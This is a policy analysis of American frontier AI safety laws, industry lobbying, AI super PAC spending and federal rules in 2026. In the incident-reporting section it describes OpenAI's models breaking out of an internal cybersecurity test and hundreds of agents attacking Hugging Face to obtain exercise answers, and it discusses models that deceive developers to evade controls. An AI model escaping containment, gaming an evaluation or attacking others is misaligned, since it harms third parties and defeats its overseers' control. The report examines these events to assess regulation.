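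SB 53 has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each new model that covers, for example, its intended uses. Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also send summaries to the state of the risks from models it uses only internally.

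Each company decides what its framework contains, but breaking it then violates the law. If a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon and then skips a test, the attorney general can seek a fine even though nobody has been hurt. The state has no such case against a company that never made the promise.

Legislators followed the experts' advice on trust more closely than their advice on verification. CSIS reports that the July draft required large developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the final text only requires them to disclose whether they used one. An earlier draft would also have let the attorney general update the law's definitions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the final version instead has the state's technology department recommend changes to the legislature. This makes it harder for an official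 to widen the law or for a less sympathetic one to narrow it.

### New York's rewritten RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted the next month that it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. The bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

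Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York's RAISE Act to be closer to California's SB 53. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes the following year, and because they could veto the bill instead, they have a good deal of power over its wording. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and in 2026 the legislature replaced most of it with text modelled on SB 53. The new text dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

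Some of the changes strengthened the act. CSIS notes that the rewritten law added models that escape human control to its list of catastrophic risks and lowered the threshold for mass casualties from 100 people to 50. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. It created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers, a job the original act had given to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, which had many other duties.

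The June version had also covered "distilled" models, which a developer trains cheaply on the output of a larger model. CSIS suggests that New York was reacting to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released such a model in January 2025. CSIS thinks legislators dropped the clause because it named one technique, and a developer could have reached the same result with another. If so, removing the clause was a reasonable correction, but legislators did not replace it with anything more general.

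### Illinois adds audits

The Illinois law is the strictest of the three and met the least opposition. The state's House of Representatives approved the bill unanimously on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill in the legislature.

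The Illinois law requires each large developer to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins says California and New York have no equivalent. The Illinois Senate's version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, explains how the audits would work. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises without taking copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

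These audits check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. They do not test the model, so a company that faithfully carried out a weak framework could pass. SB 1047's audits had the same limit. The audits are still useful because the attorney general's staff could not easily discover from outside that a company had skipped a test it promised to run.

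The table compares the three laws with SB 1047, using details from CSIS and from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as passed in June 2025 | New York, RAISE as rewritten | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 1047, plus distilled models costing over $5 million | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
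| **What they must do** | Publish a protocol, take reasonable care, keep a means of shutdown, hold back models with unreasonable risk, report incidents in 72 hours | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report incidents in 15 days | Publish a protocol, hold back models with unreasonable risk, report incidents in 72 hours | As SB 53, but incidents in 72 hours | As SB 53, but incidents in 72 hours; pay for audits |
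| **Who checks** | Attorney general; yearly independent audits | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Attorney general; homeland security division | Office in the financial regulator; attorney general | Emergency management agency; attorney general; yearly independent audits |
| **Penalty** | 10 per cent of training cost, then 30 per cent, only after harm or an imminent threat; damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
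| **When it starts** | Audits and fines from January 2026 | January 2026 | 90 days after signing | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

### What legislators gave up, and what they got

The biggest loss is the duty to prevent harm. Under SB 1047, a company whose precautions fell short of reasonable care would have broken the law whatever its own protocol said. Under the three state laws, a developer with poor precautions complies as long as it describes them accurately and carries them out. It can still face an ordinary lawsuit if its carelessness injures somebody. The Illinois Senate's text preserves existing remedies but gives injured people no new right to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, would have shielded a developer from liability for catastrophic harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly,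 provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

SB 53's maximum fine is lower than SB 1047's, but its expected fine can be higher because it applies to any violation, whereas SB 1047's applied only after harm or an imminent threat. Suppose one violation in fifty leads to harm, and the state catches half of all violations, including every harmful one. For a company that had spent $100 million on training, SB 1047's fine for a first violation was at most $10 million, so the maximum expected fine was $200,000. Under SB 53, which caps the fine at $1 million, it is $500,000. On these assumptions, SB 1047's is higher only for training runs that cost more than $250 million, though SB 1047 also exposed companies to damages.

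Both figures are tiny for a frontier developer. In the two-firm example, the penalty for skipping safety work had to exceed 22 in a market worth 100. In a $10 billion market, that is $2.2 billion. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company publish a document that costs less than that to write, but it will not make the company delay a profitable model. Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state could count several violations in a single day. Even so, the state would need more than two thousand violations to reach $2.2 billion.

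The revenue test also lets a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue train a model as large as OpenAI's without publishing a framework. SB 1047 would have covered such a laboratory. A draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to warn the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but CSIS reports that legislators dropped the clause. The revenue test spares universities and young companies paperwork, but SB 1047's test of training cost would have spared most of them too.

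Outsiders cannot easily tell how many companies the laws cover. CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, using public estimates by the research group Epoch AI. That is probably too few, because developers rarely disclose how much computing they use, and the Illinois text counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

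SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower than SB 1047's, which extended to contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had restricted who qualifies. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a software engineer who notices a dangerous fault may not be covered. California's general law already protects any employee who reports a crime or a breach of regulations, so the gap matters most for dangers that involve no such violation. There may be many of these, because SB 53 leaves most precautions to the companies. CSIS found that New York had dropped whistleblower protections, while Illinois included them.

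In return, the public gets documents that companies used to publish voluntarily and could withdraw or ignore. A developer that weakens its framework must now publish the new version with its reasons. It must also tell the truth about its risks. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The institute favours free markets, so its support suggests that disclosure rules appeal to people who would have opposed SB 1047. Bailey's argument is stronger against technical mandates, which become outdated quickly, than against a general duty of reasonable care, because courts can adjust what counts as reasonable as the technology changes.

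### Who asked for the changes

Companies' positions changed as the bills did. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a constitutional argument against such bills. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the firm in September 2025, argued that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should regulate only harmful uses within their borders. It named proposals in California and New York as bills that went too far.

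The San Francisco Public Press attributed much of the weakening of SB 53 to industry lobbying. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that safety and liability provisions were traded away to get the bill passed. CSIS likewise describes fierce opposition to compulsory outside evaluation in New York, which removed the requirement from the RAISE Act. CSIS treats both states as examples of how fragile this requirement is when industry objects.

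These accounts are weaker evidence than Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, because they show what the industry as a whole opposed but not which company secured which change. Wiener had also left most of the liability provisions out of the July version of SB 53, before the final round of lobbying, probably because of the 2024 veto. The industry's victory that year may therefore have shaped SB 53 more than anything it did in 2025.

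### Frameworks, incidents and the first lawsuit

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards that it had not applied. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

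The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow rules they wrote themselves. OpenAI was vulnerable to the accusation because its framework was fairly specific. A company that promises only to "take appropriate measures" gives the state very little to enforce, so a cautious lawyer would advise making fewer promises. The law encourages companies to make more promises only through publicity, since customers, investors and journalists can compare companies' frameworks.

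Critics say xAI has met its obligation with a cursory framework. The version it published in August 2025, before SB 53 passed, addressed the danger of losing control of a model partly by capping the model's rate of lying on a standard honesty test at 50%. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds but does not let the state reject them for being too lenient. Ziosi and colleagues say that how detailed frameworks should be is one of the questions California still has to settle. If the state requires little detail, xAI's approach will be the easiest way to comply, and other companies may copy it.

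The incident-reporting requirement failed in its first major case. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity exercise, that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

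The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts. Theft of a model and loss of control over one count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts too, but requires a disaster. The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models were taking a test of hacking, not deception, so this part might apply. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the breach triggered reporting duties under any of the three states' definitions.

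By contrast, OpenAI did notify the EU, according to Euractiv. SB 1047 would probably have required a report too, because its definition included a model acting dangerously without a user's request. Near misses are reported so that people can learn from them before anyone dies, and a definition that usually requires a death defeats that purpose. A broader definition could swamp officials with trivial reports, but an attack by hundreds of agents on another company would not be one of them.

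On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, which his office had been investigating. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security and accused OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) also describes the case as being about missing safeguards. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but California's older consumer protection laws also forbid misleading the public. The suit alone therefore does not show that SB 53 is effectively enforced, though it does show that a state can act against a frontier developer when it chooses to.

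Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals each year from 2027, and is still working out how to sort the information it receives. Few people understand these laws well, and the companies can afford to hire them. The office has hired Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, but Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on it, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI.

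### Cheap laws or a first layer

Perhaps these laws survive because they cost developers so little. Once California and New York had removed the expensive provisions, leading companies had little reason to fight the rest, since they were already doing much of what remained. As of December 2026, the Justice Department's task force had not challenged the frontier laws, choosing cases in Colorado and Minnesota instead. If this explanation is right, a state that requires more will meet the resistance that defeated SB 1047.

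The state laws may instead be a foundation for stricter rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as apparently coordinated. California established the disclosures, New York added an oversight office, and Illinois added audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the other states' definitions and thresholds. Shared definitions make each new requirement cheaper for companies to meet, and they weaken the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few developers could afford to avoid all three states.

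States could also share enforcement. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes passing confidential safety reports between states through a secure system that financial regulators already operate. A state with no AI specialists could then benefit from New York's.

Illinois's audits are the best evidence for this more hopeful view, because two states had already tried and failed to require outside checks. Companies' support for the audits counts against the idea that every costly addition must fail, though an audit is not very costly. If one cost $5 million a year, it would consume 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company required to have one, and 0.05 per cent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic also already had frameworks and safety staff for an auditor to examine. Patashnik's work suggests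 that this kind of investment weakens opposition to a rule.

The Hugging Face attack changed OpenAI's position further. Constantin reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. By then, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had found that its forthcoming Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and had paused some internal work on it. The company may have concluded that the law was too weak. It was also facing public criticism, and stronger duties for every developer would burden its competitors too. These motives are compatible, and legislators can accept the offer without knowing which was strongest.

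They had little time to do so before the legislative session closed at the end of August. On 4 September Wiener, the New York legislator Alex Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech asked leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). All three had promoted their states' frontier laws, so their appeal for voluntary action was a sign that those laws did not yet cover the problem. In November Ziosi and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

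So far, the states have added ways to find out what developers do, but have not enacted a duty that could force a developer to delay a model. New York had such a duty in June 2025 but removed it before it took effect. That is the most direct evidence against the idea that the laws simply become stronger over time. The evidence for it is that each state has kept SB 53's basic disclosures, and that Illinois went beyond them less than a year after California decided not to.

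Bonta and a state senator have put forward a bill in California to slow the development of AI, with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits". This is a harder test than SB 53, which developers could comply with mostly by writing down what they already did. A speed limit would make them lose time against competitors, and the two-firm example suggests they will resist that most, unless they believe the limit will bind everyone.

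## Lobbying, campaign money and public opinion, 2023 to 2026

Legislators in California and New York dropped the most expensive duties from their frontier AI bills, and companies that disliked those duties had several ways to press for their removal. They could hire lobbyists or leave the work to a trade association, which can take an unpopular position without embarrassing any one member. They could also send legislators replacement wording, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Meta tried, less openly, to add wording to a Senate bill on children's online safety to give the industry immunity from lawsuits over child safety and privacy.

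Companies also threaten to move away or withhold products. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California. Meta said the same year that it would withhold its next models for handling both images and text from the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Legislators can't easily tell whether such a threat is serious before they pass the law.

Companies also give expert advice, often because officials ask for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this makes AI especially prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public rules towards its own interests. The technology changes quickly, and a few companies hold most of the resources and know far more about AI than the officials who regulate them.

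### Studies of capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

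The study's seventeen interviews can identify channels of influence, but the counts only show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often it changes a law. The study also came out before the AI industry set up its large campaign committees in 2025.

When an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments, researchers can measure influence more directly by comparing what each commenter wanted with how the final rule differs from the draft. Yackee and Yackee (2006), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), did this for more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments. They found that business comments influenced the final rules and other comments did not. Federal agencies have written few binding AI rules that could be studied this way. The closest equivalent is the comparison of Anthropic's letter with the August 2024 text of SB 1047.

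*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes part of the usual account of regulatory capture, arguing that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It also argues that many other groups, including lawyers, schools, hospitals and media companies, would try to influence an AI regulator. The defeat of the 2025 moratorium supports the second point, because concern for performers and children contributed more to that defeat than any AI company did.

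### Federal lobbying totals

The big technology companies still spend much more on federal lobbying than the specialist AI developers. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which uses Bloomberg's figures, puts Meta's spending in 2025 at $26.3 million, more than any other company in any industry. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 figure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.1 million by Bloomberg's count and $16.6 million by Issue One's. Raw Story reported Issue One's figure as a rise of 12 per cent on 2024.

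OpenAI and Anthropic started with much smaller lobbying budgets, but their spending is growing faster. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, each a company record at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter Issue One recorded $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and nearly $6 million for Meta. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

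The watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $37 million on lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026, roughly half of it in 2026. POGO evidently counts differently from Issue One. Its figures imply that the three companies spent $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million.

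These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, and the companies want different things, so the totals don't measure opposition to safety rules. Anthropic is an exception to the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO. Anthropic outspends OpenAI, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among the main subjects of Anthropic's lobbying. The company has supported several safety laws, though it does not always want the stricter version of a rule, as its letter on SB 1047 showed.

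The federal figures also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where legislators wrote all the American frontier safety laws. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) repeats a claim that the industry has spent more than $1 billion fighting state regulation, but gives no source.

Influence would be hard to infer even from complete spending figures, because companies lobby hardest when they feel threatened. Spending therefore tends to rise with the number of strict proposals, which could make lobbying look like a cause of regulation. The three companies that POGO tracked spent 23 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, when Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it.

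### Leading the Future and Public First

The industry's campaign money goes mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate that spending with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

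Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Filings with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure includes money held by nonprofit groups, which may explain part of the gap.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the network, according to The Next Web. A further donation, reported in July, came on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. This condition may have had little practical effect if the donation freed other money for campaigning.

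Both networks support candidates from both parties. Sledge calculated that they spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores.

### The Bores race

Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent roughly $13 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. All pro-safety groups together spent $19 million, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote.

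Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but its spending may not have been the cause. Lasher was already the favourite, had the backing of the outgoing congressman, Jerry Nadler, and benefited from $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores also had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

The result did little for opponents of regulation, since the $8.1 million at most changed which supporter of AI regulation won the nomination. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. He said on election night that he would not take his cues from either company.

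An attack on one candidate can still be worth the money if it scares other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to them. Leading the Future warns that it will target anyone who promotes regulation without the industry's input, and Public First promises to support those who do.

Election results cannot show whether the warning works, because state legislators who decide not to sponsor a safety bill because of what happened to Bores leave no record of the bills they would have written. Some evidence suggests it does not work, since Lasher did not change his position and candidates elsewhere continued to campaign for AI safety rules.

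### The November midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the 2026 cycle, according to the tracker cited by Stan. They became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

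The table shows some of the races in which the two networks spent money. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Network and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Texas 8th district** | Leading the Future: $500,000 for Jessica Steinmann, Republican, in the primary | Won the primary |
| **North Carolina 1st district** | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
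| **South Carolina Senate** | Leading the Future: between $4.1 million and $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Lost in November |
| **Alabama 2nd district** | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| **Colorado 8th district** | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost in November |
| **Nebraska Senate** | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary | Won in November |

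A political committee can build an impressive record by backing candidates who would have won without it. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that they had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending on safe seats can still make sense, because a grateful winner will vote on AI bills for years, but those wins don't show whether the money moved voters.

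The losses are also weak evidence, because Democrats won control of Congress in November and most Republicans whom either AI network had backed in close races lost. Graham might have lost even without the AI industry's money, although her opponent, Annie Andrews, made an issue of it by calling her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

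### What voters want, and how much they care

National surveys consistently find support for regulating AI. In a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57 per cent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

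A YouGov poll commissioned in late 2025 by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, found that opponents of federal preemption outnumbered supporters by about three to one. The institute had itself opposed the moratorium, and the polls on SB 1047 showed how much wording can change the answers. A question that offered a strong national safety law in exchange for weaker state powers might well have produced a different result. The Gallup question is more useful because it included a trade-off, though only one.

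Broad support for a law may have little effect on a politician if few voters choose a candidate because of it. Suppose 200,000 people vote in a district and 70 per cent of them favour a safety law, but only one supporter in 200 would switch candidates over it. A politician who opposes the law loses 700 votes. If an industry committee pays for advertisements, on any subject, that turn 1 per cent of all voters against a politician who supports the law, that politician loses 2,000 votes, so opposing the law is safer even though most voters want it.

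AI was a minor issue for most voters in the first half of 2026. Rogelberg reports that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th. But it had risen more than any other issue. In the example, if one supporter in 50 would switch instead of one in 200, opposing the law loses 2,800 votes, and the advertisements no longer outweigh that loss.

By November, voters clearly cared about one AI issue, data centres. They rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that anger over data centres had helped Democrats in important races. Many people object to data centres because of electricity bills, water use or noise, none of which a frontier safety law would change. A politician can satisfy them by blocking a building permit, without changing the deadline for reporting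 a stolen model. The anger probably helps safety bills indirectly by making it riskier to side openly with AI companies, but it is less likely to make voters notice when a committee removes an audit requirement.

### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure in favour of preemption comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which expects preemption to save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, so "saving" is a misleading word for most of it.

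CCIA argues that without state laws, businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive, so the economy would grow and the government would collect more tax. CCIA chose its own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of national income, so collecting another $561 billion over ten years would require roughly $3.3 trillion of extra output. That is $330 billion a year, or around 1 per cent of the American economy. For these assumptions to hold, state AI laws would have to be reducing output by that much. If they reduced it by a quarter as much, the extra revenue would be about $140 billion.

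Some state laws probably do slow adoption. The assessments and appeals required by Colorado's original AI Act, for example, gave employers a reason to put off buying hiring tools. But California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law bind only developers, so a company that buys a chatbot has no duties under them. Those laws could slow adoption only by delaying models, and so far they have required little that would delay one. Very little of the $600 billion can therefore come from overriding frontier safety laws.

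The estimate also leaves out the harm the laws might prevent. The losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe would exceed the extra tax revenue. Smaller failures could also slow adoption by making customers distrust AI. A fair comparison would weigh the growth lost to state laws against the harm they avoid, and include the cost of any federal rules that replaced them.

### Connecticut and Utah

CCIA also fights state bills individually, and it lost in Connecticut. It opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026. On 7 May its state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill. OpenAI and its allies made much the same argument to Newsom about SB 1047 in 2024. He vetoed that bill, but not for that reason.

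A much narrower bill died in the Utah Senate. HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish plans for safety and child protection, and protected whistleblowers. It applied only to models above 10^26 operations and capped penalties at $1 million. A House committee approved it unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. According to The Next Web, officials had been urging Fiefia for two weeks to drop the bill, but had not suggested any changes that would make it acceptable.

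The White House made no campaign donation in Utah, so its influence there would not appear in a lobbying total. The industry may have asked for its help, since Trump's policy on state AI laws matches what Leading the Future wants, but the letter doesn't show that. Party loyalty explains the two outcomes better than money does. Republican senators in Utah had good reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president, while a Democratic governor in Connecticut could refuse a trade association with little political risk.

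## Washington turns to federal safety rules, March to December 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to override state AI laws. Five weeks earlier, it had told Utah's senate leader that it opposed a frontier AI bill there. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would instead create federal rules for frontier developers and let states keep stronger ones, but none is law.

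### A hacking model and an export ban

The White House began to change course in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that officials had until then spent months dismissing AI's national security risks, and had dealt with state safety laws mainly by trying to override them. Afterwards some of them spoke of balancing innovation and safety, and considered requiring developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, as drug companies must for a new medicine.

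The order President Trump signed in early June was milder. It set up voluntary reviews in which certain developers share a model with the federal government before release so that officials can assess its risks to national security and computer systems. The National Security Agency, which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, leads the tests of the models' hacking ability.

On 12 June the Commerce Department took a much harsher step against a single company, forbidding Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had just released the model, which is of the same class as Mythos, to the public. The department used export controls, which normally stop firms from sending sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, and Bullock writes that in practice the company had to withdraw the model from everyone.

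Legislators in California and New York had tried to create a duty to hold back dangerous models, but Newsom vetoed the California bill and Hochul removed the duty when she rewrote New York's RAISE Act. The federal government now held back a model without any AI law. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, took no view on whether the decision was right, since that depended on how serious the underlying vulnerability was. He objected to the method, because officials seemed surprised by the problem, used powers that were not designed for AI and might not extend that far, and gave Anthropic no due process.

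### Audits in exchange for preemption

Eight days before the ban, two House members released a draft of the kind of statute Bullock wanted. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that Mythos had persuaded her. Their Great American AI Act was 269 pages long and also covered school lessons, layoffs and research computing. Neither member appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders.

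The draft's rules for frontier developers followed California's SB 53 closely, in places almost word for word. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, and frontier developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows one useful difference, which is that an incident could count under the draft even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's law usually requires death or injury. But the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which California's definition includes.

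The main addition was a requirement that each large developer bring in an "independent verification organisation" to audit it within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, would license these auditors. Unlike Illinois's auditors, they would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, as well as whether it had followed the rules.

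Bullock considered this the best federal plan anyone had published, largely because CAISI would write the rules for auditors. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, and requires only that the auditors be competent and follow accepted standards. Under that arrangement, he expected auditors to compete for customers by giving them as little trouble as possible. CAISI could set minimum standards for audits, write conflict-of-interest rules, and revoke an auditor's licence. He also argued that if AI becomes a grave security problem within a few years, only the federal government will have the resources to deal with it. Because the necessary expertise takes years to build, he thought the government should start early, even with modest rules.

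He also found gaps in the draft. CAISI could fine a company that refused to hire an auditor, but it was unclear what would happen to one that hired an auditor and ignored the findings. The draft protected employees who reported breaches of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. The Commerce Department would run the system under Howard Lutnick, who had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

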